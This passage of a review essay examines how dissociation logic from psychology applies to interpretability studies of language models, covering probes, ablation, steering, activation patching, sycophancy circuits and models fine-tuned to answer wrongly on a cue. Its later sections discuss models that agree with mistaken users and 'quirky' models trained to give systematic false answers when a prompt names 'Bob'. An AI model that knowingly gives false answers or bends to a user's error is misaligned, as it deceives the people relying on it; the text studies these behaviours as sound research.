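The same improvements show no interaction in accuracy, a larger gain for the probe in *d*′ and a larger gain for the output in AUC. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) describes how researchers have drawn wrong conclusions about forgetting and ageing from interactions like these. They are "removable" because stretching or compressing the scale can eliminate them without changing the order of any scores. No such rescaling can turn a fall into a rise, so an interaction in which the probe improves and the output gets worse is not removable.

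*Precise Answers to Vague Questions* adds that interactions can appear or disappear when a scale has a floor or a ceiling. Accuracy on balanced yes-or-no questions has a practical floor at 50%. If the accuracy of the model's answers is already at 50%, a harder prompt can lower the probe's accuracy while leaving the answers' accuracy unchanged, even if the prompt affects both in the same way.

An interaction test is the right way to check whether a probe's lead is larger in one condition than in another on a stated scale, but it cannot show that the probe and the output depend on different processes. According to *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind*, several well-known dissociations disappeared when researchers analysed them without assuming a particular scale.

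### The dispute over double dissociations

In neuropsychology, a double dissociation usually involves two patients. For example, one can read irregular words such as "yacht" aloud but not invented words such as "slint", while the other has the opposite problem. Max Coltheart and others took this as evidence that the brain has two routes for reading, one that looks up whole words and one that applies spelling rules.

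Tim Shallice defended such inferences in his 1988 book *From Neuropsychology to Mental Structure*. The first patient's results alone could mean that invented words are harder, so that any damage would affect them first. The second patient rules out that explanation, because it would require each task to be harder than the other. Shallice accepted that systems without separate modules might also produce double dissociations. Coltheart and Martin Davies argued in 2003 that no data can prove a theory by ruling out every alternative, and that critics should offer a rival explanation that fits the patients' results equally well.

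In 1995, David Plaut used a network that learned to get from a word's spelling to its meaning. One set of connections led to the meaning, and another set, the "clean-up" connections, refined it. Damage to the first set harmed performance on abstract words more, but severe damage to the clean-up connections harmed performance on concrete words more. Yet the network used both sets for both kinds of word. The double dissociation reflected a real difference between the two sets of connections, but not a separate module for each kind of word, as a reader of the results would naturally infer.

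In 1988, John Dunn and Kim Kirsner raised a different doubt, that a single quantity can improve one measure while worsening another. For example, being more cautious makes people more accurate but slower. If two measures only move in opposite directions, they fit a single falling curve when plotted against each other, so one quantity could explain both. Dunn and Kirsner therefore asked for a "reversed association", in which two measures move together between some conditions and in opposite directions between others. Case 2 in the table of prompts has this pattern.

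Guy Van Orden and colleagues argued in 2001 that the reasoning is circular. Researchers need a theory of the modules before they can decide which patients have "pure" damage to one. If a patient does not fit the theory, researchers can always add another module.

More recently, the psychologist Gregory Ashby argued that many weak dissociations can together strongly support a two-system theory, for example if the theory predicts ten in advance, all ten occur and no one-system theory explains them. Dunn and colleagues reply that a dissociation in which one measure does not move has "no evidential value", because a slight change in that measure would fit a single curve in one direction but not in the other. Even 100 dissociations would give no support for two systems if each was consistent with a single curve.

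Ashby's argument is stronger if all ten results use the same measures, because one curve then has to fit all ten at once. But Dunn and colleagues also say that no statistical method can count "systems", because researchers don't agree on what a system is. Sternberg's criterion provides a definition, and researchers can alter or disable chosen parts of a language model to test whether the model meets it.

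### Two planning abilities

Two studies from 2026 claim to have found separate abilities or stages in language models. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open models on 1,040 planning problems of eight types. The models answered directly, after written reasoning or, in most cases, also with scratch files. Huang and colleagues distinguish "operational reasoning", about the immediate effects of actions, from "structural enumeration", about what any sequence of actions could achieve. Operational ability rose steeply with model size, but structural ability hardly changed.

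Their analysis uses a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is σ(θ − *b*), where θ is the model's ability and *b* is the problem's difficulty. The version with two abilities multiplies two such probabilities, so strength in one ability cannot fully make up for weakness in the other. It correctly predicted whether the model would be right or wrong for 86.1% of held-out answers, compared with 84.7% for the version with one ability.

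Huang and colleagues also tried a version that adds the two abilities, σ(θ₁ + θ₂ − *d*). It did little better than the version with one ability, and they infer that the abilities are not interchangeable. But the formula uses only the sum of the two abilities, which is a single number, so it can't make any prediction that the version with one ability couldn't. The similar performance of the two versions is therefore not evidence about the abilities.

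The one-ability version is also rigid, because it assumes that the chance of success rises equally steeply with ability on every problem. If structural ability barely differs between models, multiplying by the second probability does little more than cap the chance of success on each problem. A version with one ability and some problems that even good models usually get wrong could produce similar results.

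Huang and colleagues compared statistical models using AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that penalise each extra parameter. Both favoured two abilities over one. But BIC's penalty depends on the sample size, and the published values imply a sample size of 9, although there were 1,040 problems and about 30 combinations of language model and condition. With a sample size of 10 or more, BIC would favour one ability. Assuming two abilities also gave better predictions of held-out answers, a result that does not depend on this calculation, but assuming three or four improved the predictions slightly further.

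A later experiment gives more direct evidence. In one condition, the model received a correct list of the reachable facts in each problem. In another, labelled "retry" in the table, it analysed its failures and tried again. The table gives accuracy on three types of problem. A landmark is a fact that must become true at some point in every successful plan. Huang and colleagues count reachable facts and landmarks as structural and the effects of actions as operational.

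| Model | Condition | Reachable facts | Landmarks | Effects of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Retry | 63.1% | 65.4% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | List | 70.0% | 52.3% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Retry | 50.8% | 66.2% | 84.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | List | 66.2% | 59.2% | 76.2% |

Both models did better with the list than with the retry on the 130 problems about reachable facts, but worse on the 130 about the effects of actions. If we average the two models and treat the results as independent, both differences are significant (p ≈ 0.01 and 0.02). This is a double dissociation, so a single ability is unlikely to explain the results.

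But landmarks and reachable facts also moved in opposite directions, although both supposedly depend on structural enumeration. The fall on landmarks is significant too (p ≈ 0.02). By the same reasoning, structural enumeration would itself consist of at least two abilities.

The list also gives a model much of what it needs to answer a question about reachable facts. A sheet of geometry formulas would help a student in geometry but not in algebra, and this would not show that the student has separate abilities for the two subjects. When scores move in opposite directions, more than one thing is affecting them, and here one of those things is the help in the prompt.

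Huang and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. The probe was right 66% of the time, and the models' own judgments were right 50% of the time. In 32% of cases the probe was right and the model was wrong, which they call "externalization failure". The reverse happened in 16% of cases, calculated from their other figures. We would expect 33% and 17% if the models had guessed at random, so these failures do not show that the models had particular trouble expressing what the probe found. The comparison also uses accuracy, which depends on the decision threshold, so a misplaced threshold could explain some of the gap.

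They had predicted that the correct list would help most on problems where both the probe and the model had been wrong. The list corrected 14.3% of those problems and 12.2% of the externalization failures, but the difference was not significant.

### Three stages of processing

Santana and Vico (2026) claim in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* that a model's processing divides into "three dissociable stages": attention, an internal state and behaviour. They gave Qwen3.5-4B 50 tasks that required a tool which always failed. Once the model had made at least five failed attempts and its uncertainty had risen enough, they sent it one of five messages or none.

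Two messages gave technical advice and two offered reassurance, for example by telling the model that the failure was not its fault and it could stop. Each pair had an impersonal version and a first-person one. The fifth message contained the words of the first-person reassurance in random order. Santana and Vico measured how much attention the model paid to the message, the scores of eight probes trained on emotional stories, and how often the model gave up. They do not claim that the model has feelings.

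| Message | Attention | "Desperate" probe | "Sorry" probe | Gave up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, impersonal | 0.250 | 0.40 | −0.60 | 8% |
| Scrambled | 0.548 | 0.31 | −0.57 | 8% |
| Technical, first-person | 0.295 | 0.27 | −0.53 | 12% |
| Reassuring, impersonal | 0.466 | 0.17 | −0.10 | 14% |
| Reassuring, first-person | 0.427 | −0.08 | 0.05 | 36% |

The attention a message received and how often the model gave up do not fit a single curve. Both were higher for the first-person reassurance than for the impersonal technical message. But the first-person reassurance received less attention than the impersonal reassurance and led the model to give up more often. These differences were significant, and the pattern is a reversed association. It is not very surprising, because how much attention a message receives is separate from what it recommends. For example, the scrambled message received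 the most attention but contained no intelligible advice.

The claim that the internal state is separate from behaviour has less support. Santana and Vico argue that both reassuring messages produced similar scores on seven of the eight probes, but only the first-person version changed behaviour. However, with each step down the table, the rate of giving up rises, the "desperate" score falls and the "sorry" score rises. A single quantity could produce both the probe scores and the behaviour if small changes near the end of its range had a large effect on behaviour.

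The "stubborn" probe fits less well. Its score was 1.05 after the impersonal technical message, 0.67 after the impersonal reassurance and 0.93 after the first-person reassurance. Giving up became more common from each message to the next, but the score fell and then rose. If that rise is reliable, this probe is better evidence against a single source than the seven probes with similar scores for the two reassuring messages.

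Santana and Vico also conclude that the effect on behaviour needs both reassurance and the first person. The interaction between content and style was significant for the number of attempts (p = 0.046) but not for giving up (p = 0.107). Both interactions are removable, because each combination of content and style changed behaviour in the same direction, only by different amounts. The first-person message clearly had the largest effect, with an average of 27 attempts compared with 31 to 33 for the other messages. But it also gave permission more directly, with "You can stop if you want" in place of "The option to stop is available". Santana and Vico acknowledge that this difference in wording could explain some of the result.

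The order of the supposed stages is also uncertain. The attention weights and the probe scores both came from the model's last full-attention layer, so they cannot show that one stage precedes the other. Santana and Vico did not test whether changing the model's internal states would change its behaviour, and they recommend such experiments as a next step.

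## Causal tests for separate mechanisms in language models

To test whether a model uses the information that a probe finds, researchers change or remove one part of the computation, keep the question the same and check whether the answer changes. A hidden state and an answer might be correlated only because something about the question affects both. If the answer changes when researchers alter only the state, then the state itself affects the answer.

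To test for two mechanisms, researchers also have to check whether a probe can still recover the right answer after each intervention.

### Three kinds of intervention

The simplest way to erase information is to remove one direction from the hidden state. If *v* is a vector of length 1, the edited state is

*h*′ = *h* − (*v*·*h*)*v*.

Every edited state has a value of zero along *v*, so a probe that reads only this direction falls to chance.

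Erasing a direction *v* can also remove part of another feature. If that feature's direction has a cosine of *c* with *v*, the share removed is *c*². Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared the directions for agreement with mistaken users and for false statements. Their cosines ranged from 0.43 to 0.81, so erasing one would remove between 18% and 66% of the other.

Erasure can also remove too little, because other parts of the model may hold the same information. Researchers often disable attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. When Pandey replaced the output of selected heads with its average, the effect was clear in a 7B model but not at 70B, although other interventions on the same heads did affect the larger models. The larger models probably have backup heads. A component may therefore matter in normal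 use even if disabling it has little effect.

Some studies test whether a model needs a component by setting that component's output to zero. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) that these outputs are seldom zero in normal use. The model may therefore fail because zeroing made its hidden states abnormal, even if it didn't need the component.

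Steering adds a direction instead of removing one: *h*′ = *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. It can produce behaviour unrelated to the information the model encodes. Under forced choice, let *u* again be the vector for YES minus the vector for NO. Adding α*u* to the final hidden state raises the logit margin by α|*u*|² on every question. This is equivalent to moving the decision threshold, and a large enough α would make any model answer YES to every question.

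The third method, activation patching, copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model's logit for answer D is 4 higher than its logit for answer B, but 2 lower when the user suggests B. Researchers record a hidden state in the run without the suggestion and insert it at the same place in the run with the suggestion. If D's logit is now 1 higher than B's, the copied state has reversed (1 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 50% of the suggestion's effect.

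Copied states come from real runs, so they are less likely to be abnormal. But copying a state transfers all the information in it. Near the end of the network, that information includes the chosen answer, so copying it will change the output regardless of where the choice was made.

### What a two-way test requires

Sternberg's criterion for separate mechanisms requires two interventions, one that changes the model's answer without changing the knowledge a probe can decode, and another that does the reverse. The figures below are invented for illustration.

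| | Probe's AUC | Logit margin's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Intervention A | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Intervention B | 0.65 | 0.77 |

If the probe does significantly worse after intervention B than after A, and the margin does significantly worse after A than after B, damage to a single quantity that supports both measures can't explain both differences. This holds even if each intervention affects both measures. Claiming that an intervention "spared" a measure, however, requires an equivalence test.

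A model with only one mechanism can produce this pattern. Information in a language model flows from earlier layers to later ones, so an intervention in layer 25 cannot alter what a probe reads at the same token in layer 15. The probe will still work even if the intervention changes the model's answers. And if a probe relies on a direction that the model ignores, erasing that direction will make the probe fail without changing the answers.

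In the example of a hidden state with two noisy copies of one verdict, only one copy reaches the output. Erasing the unused copy lowers the best probe's accuracy from 76% to 69% without affecting the answers, and scrambling the output vector ruins the answers without affecting the probe. The probe and the answers can therefore be disrupted separately even though the model has only one verdict and one route to the output. The same objection applies to *Confidence is Not Competence*, which moved hidden states along a direction of apparent belief and found that the solutions did not change.

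A stricter test would therefore show that the supposed knowledge affects the model's answers. Researchers could ask about each fact in several formats, such as YES or NO, A or B, and free text. If the mechanisms are separate, intervening on the model's internal verdict about a fact should change its answers about that fact in every format. Intervening on the mechanism for one answer format should disrupt that format for every fact and leave the other formats intact. The test also works if one mechanism feeds the other, because reversing the verdict would reverse the answer without changing the rule for turning verdicts into words.

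### Later layers that copy false examples

In *Overthinking the Truth*, an early study of this kind, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked at models that imitate mistakes. They gave 11 models text-classification prompts with up to 40 worked examples. In some prompts, every label was wrong in a consistent way, so all sports articles might be labelled "business". They adjusted the decision thresholds, so a simple preference for one label can't explain the results.

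They read each layer with the "logit lens", which applies the model's final output step to an earlier hidden state. Unlike a probe, it needs no training, but it can find only information already in the form the output step uses. Accuracy with correct and false examples was similar in the early layers and then diverged, in GPT-J at about layer 13 or 14 on most datasets. With false examples, the last layers lowered accuracy.

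The table shows GPT-J's average accuracy on 14 datasets when Halawi and colleagues disabled parts of every layer after the sixteenth. MLPs are the blocks that process each token separately.

| Disabled after layer 16 | False examples | Correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| MLPs | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Both | 47.7% | 64.0% |

Disabling the late heads raised accuracy by 10.2 points with false examples and lowered it by 1.1 points with correct ones. The difference of 11.3 points is nearly four standard errors, even if we treat the four scores as independent. In GPT-NeoX, however, disabling the late heads made almost no difference with either kind of example.

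Halawi and colleagues then picked five GPT-J heads that attended to the labels of similar earlier examples. Disabling them closed 38.9% of the gap between correct and false prompts on average, while disabling five random heads barely narrowed it.

GPT-J has late attention heads that copy labels from the prompt, and when the examples are correct, it classifies about as well without them. This is good evidence for two stages, but it doesn't meet the two-way criterion, because no intervention damaged the classification and spared the copying. The early layers also didn't keep the right answer intact. With all the later layers disabled, false examples still lowered accuracy by 16 points, compared with 28 points in the full model.

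### Moving the output towards the truth

Other researchers have tried to make models state what a probe can read. Li, Patel and colleagues (*Inference-Time Intervention*, 2023) used labelled questions and answers to find attention heads whose outputs differed between true and false answers. They then shifted those outputs in the "true" direction while the model wrote. Because the shift was the same for every question, the method can't by itself show whether a model was withholding answers or needed a general change in behaviour, such as more caution.

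In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) made a different adjustment for each question. They trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. Each probe has one weight vector per option, and its vectors span a small subspace of the hidden state. Park and colleagues call these the knowledge and prediction subspaces, respectively.

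The KAPPA method makes the smallest change to the hidden state that gives the prediction probe the same scores as the knowledge probe. If the knowledge probe scores option 2 highest and the prediction probe scores option 3 highest, KAPPA changes the state so that both score option 2 highest. The table shows accuracy after applying KAPPA in six layers. "Fixed steering" adds the same direction to the hidden state for every question.

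| Model and test | Unaltered | Fixed steering | KAPPA | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 56.7% | 62.3% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BBQ-Age | 59.9% | 65.8% | 76.8% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 32.6% | 32.9% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | 58.8% | 61.1% | 64.1% | 80.1% |

On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, KAPPA closed 86% of the gap between Llama's answers and its probe, but 25% of the gap for Qwen. The gap was close to zero on most tests of academic and scientific knowledge.

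These results show that the prediction subspace influences the answer. They provide much less evidence about the knowledge subspace, because KAPPA uses it only to decide what to write into the prediction subspace. Writing the correct answers into the prediction subspace would probably raise accuracy even more, even if the model had never known them. KAPPA's gains therefore depend on how good the probe is, and the probe learned from labels. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the right choice is "undetermined" about half the time, but Llama chose it on only 13% to 27% of questions. A probe could learn from its training data how often "undetermined" is correct.

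Park and colleagues also measured the angles between the two subspaces, which were 60° to 80° in the middle layers and close to 90° later, about as expected for two random subspaces. Across eight tests, larger angles went with larger gaps in Llama (rank correlation 0.98, p = 0.001) and less clearly in Qwen (0.62, p = 0.11). But as with the two probes that Xiros and colleagues compared, the model's errors alone would tend to make the weights differ.

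Park and colleagues did not test the reverse intervention, which would change the knowledge subspace to see whether the answers stayed the same. Their study is best described as correcting a misread output, and on BBQ the problem may be largely a bias against one option. KAPPA's benefit carried over slightly to free text, where Qwen's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 41.7% to 44.2%.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

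Many models abandon a correct answer when a user states a wrong one, a behavior called sycophancy. These cases seem well suited to testing for hidden knowledge, because the model's first answer shows that it can answer the question correctly.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, added a wrong opinion to multiple-choice questions, and seven models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. The logit lens showed that Llama-3.1-8B developed a preference for the correct answer from about layer 16 to 19 when the opinion was absent, but never formed a strong one when it was present. Despite the paper's title, it seems more likely that the model never arrived at the correct answer than that it did so and then overrode it, although the logit lens could have missed a correct answer represented in some other form.

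Wang and colleagues also copied hidden states between runs with and without the opinion in the prompt. Inserting a state from the plain question reduced Llama's agreement with the opinion by 36%, and the opposite swap raised agreement to 47%. But they made these swaps at layer 32, the last layer, where the state already reflects the chosen answer. The experiment therefore can't show where the opinion began to affect the model's processing or whether a separate mechanism handled it.

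*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) solved this problem with a control. The study used science questions that a model answered correctly on their own but wrongly after a user's suggestion. A third version of each question omitted the suggestion and swapped the labels of two options. For example, the correct answer, "helium", might move from D to B, so the model's answer would also change from D to B but still be correct.

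For each layer, they copied the last token's hidden state from the plain run into the relabelled and wrong-opinion runs. In Llama, this had almost no effect on the relabelled questions before layer 17, which suggests that the model selects its answer from that layer on. On the questions with a wrong opinion, copying began to restore the original answer at around layer 12. The opinion therefore reached the last token several layers before the model selected an answer.

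The results for individual heads fitted this account. After layer 16, the heads that mattered for the opinion also mattered for the relabelling (correlation 0.85). In earlier layers the correlation was only 0.26, and some heads mattered only when there was an opinion. Disabling a few of these "opinion heads" removed most of Llama's sycophancy and hardly reduced its accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral and Gemma, the signal was spread over more heads. Eight of the ten most important early heads were the same when the model answered in free text, and eight were the same when the user described the wrong answer without naming it.

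This is strong evidence for an early stage that brings in the user's opinion and a later stage that selects an answer. It does not support the idea that the model selects the right answer and then hides it, because probes on the later heads found the correct answer in plain runs but the user's answer in runs with an opinion. For a two-way result, Chen and colleagues would also need to impair answer selection and show that opinions still had their usual influence.

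Asking only "Are you sure?" seems to activate a partly different set of heads. Only four of the top ten were the same, and several of the others encoded the model's original, correct answer while it was switching to a wrong one. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress the correct answer. But the model had just given that answer in the conversation, so the heads need not have drawn on hidden knowledge. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) likewise hypothesizes that models with written reasoning suppress an answer they know, and predicts that the traces of suppression should be clearer when the model is more confident of the correct answer.

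Pandey argues that models detect the user's error. In each of 12 models, many of the attention heads that responded most differently to right and wrong users also responded differently to true and false statements. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same in both comparisons. Setting these shared heads to zero raised agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual statements went from 69% to 70%.

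That is a large and selective effect, but it does not fit well with the claim that the heads detect falsehood for both tasks. If Gemma relied on them to judge statements, its accuracy should have fallen. Perhaps backup heads took over, or these heads matter only for resisting users. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 50% both before and after, which is uninformative because accuracy that starts at chance cannot show a loss of ability.

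Pandey's training experiment comes closer to the first half of a two-way test, because it changed the models' behaviour without changing the decodable signal. Training on examples of disagreement reduced sycophancy from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. Pandey also trained probes to distinguish right users from wrong ones and tested them on true and false statements. Their AUC changed by less than 0.026, within the equivalence margin of 0.05 that Pandey had set in advance.

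The second half failed. In the newly trained models, erasing the sycophancy direction reduced the effect Pandey measured for false statements by 18% in Mistral and 54% in Gemma. Erasing the direction for false statements reduced sycophancy by 22% in Mistral and 42% in Gemma. Some of this would follow from the overlap between the directions, so erasing only the unshared part of each direction would be a fairer test. As they stand, the results support a shared signal with a changeable response to it rather than two independent mechanisms.

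### Models trained to give wrong answers

When an ordinary language model gives a wrong answer, nobody knows for certain whether it also represents the right one internally. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created models that very probably do. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make a systematic error if it mentioned "Bob". For example, when the question is which hemisphere a city is in, Bob's answer depends on the city's longitude instead of its latitude.

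Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. They scored the probes on a scale where 0% matched a probe trained to predict Bob's answers and 100% matched a probe trained and tested on Alice's prompts. The best method scored 89%, and 75% when Bob's questions were also harder than those in the training data. Probes on the middle layers usually predicted the correct answers, while those on later layers sometimes predicted Bob's.

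The fine-tuning was itself an intervention that changed the answers in Bob's prompts but left the knowledge almost intact, since a probe trained on the correct labels had an AUC of 0.862 there and 0.867 in Alice's prompts. This is one half of the two-way test. The shift between middle and later layers suggests two stages, in which the model first computes the truth and then applies Bob's rule. But the researchers trained the model to produce a pattern of answers, not to use a particular mechanism, so even here they had to infer the internal arrangement.

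In addition problems, Bob accepts a sum if it equals the true total with its first digit raised by one. A model would probably have to work out the true total to apply this rule, so it is unsurprising that a probe can still recover the truth. A probe's success is more informative in the hemisphere task, because the model could ignore latitude altogether.

Quirky models are useful for testing whether a probe can track the truth when the output is false. They reveal little about how often this happens in ordinary models. Ordinary errors rarely come with a cue like "Bob" and may occur because the model never worked out the answer. The fine-tuning also changed the quirky models very little, which may have helped preserve the original computation. When Mallen and colleagues updated all the weights instead, the score for logistic regression on the harder questions fell from 68% to 63%. Varied wording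 was a bigger problem for CCS, the probe trained without labels, whose score on Mistral 7B fell from 67% to about zero.

### Grammar and other abilities

Hanna and colleagues tested a different pair of proposed mechanisms. Some neuroscientists argue that the human brain has a language network separate from the regions used for reasoning and factual knowledge. Hanna and colleagues looked for a similar division in five models, using five "formal" tasks, such as choosing "are" after "The keys on the cabinet", and five "functional" ones, such as naming a country's capital.

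For each task, they searched for a circuit, a small set of connections that preserves at least 85% of the model's performance when all other connections carry activations from a contrasting prompt. This tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the task, which disabling a component can't do. They then compared circuits by overlap and cross-task faithfulness. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Cross-task faithfulness is how much of the model's performance on one task can be reproduced by the circuit for another.

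| Circuits compared | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 and 0.05, depending on direction |

Circuits for two grammatical tasks overlapped hardly more than circuits for unrelated tasks, which gives little support to the idea of a single language network. The second measure gives more support, because circuits did better on tasks of their own kind and a clustering analysis put all five formal tasks in one group. The separation was clearer when Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with whole components or single neurons.

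Even so, a typical formal circuit reproduced only about a tenth of the model's performance on another formal task, so the tasks in each group mostly rely on different connections. Hanna and colleagues compared the medians but did not test whether the difference could be due to chance. A permutation test could check this by labelling five of the ten tasks "formal" in each of the 252 possible ways and counting how often the two groups separate at least as clearly as they do under the real labels.

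This study compares two things the model does, which gives it an advantage over the work on hidden knowledge, where researchers can mistake a direction the model doesn't use for an ability. The remaining step would be to disable the connections that formal circuits share and test whether grammar suffers more than factual recall, then disable those that functional circuits share and test whether factual recall suffers more.
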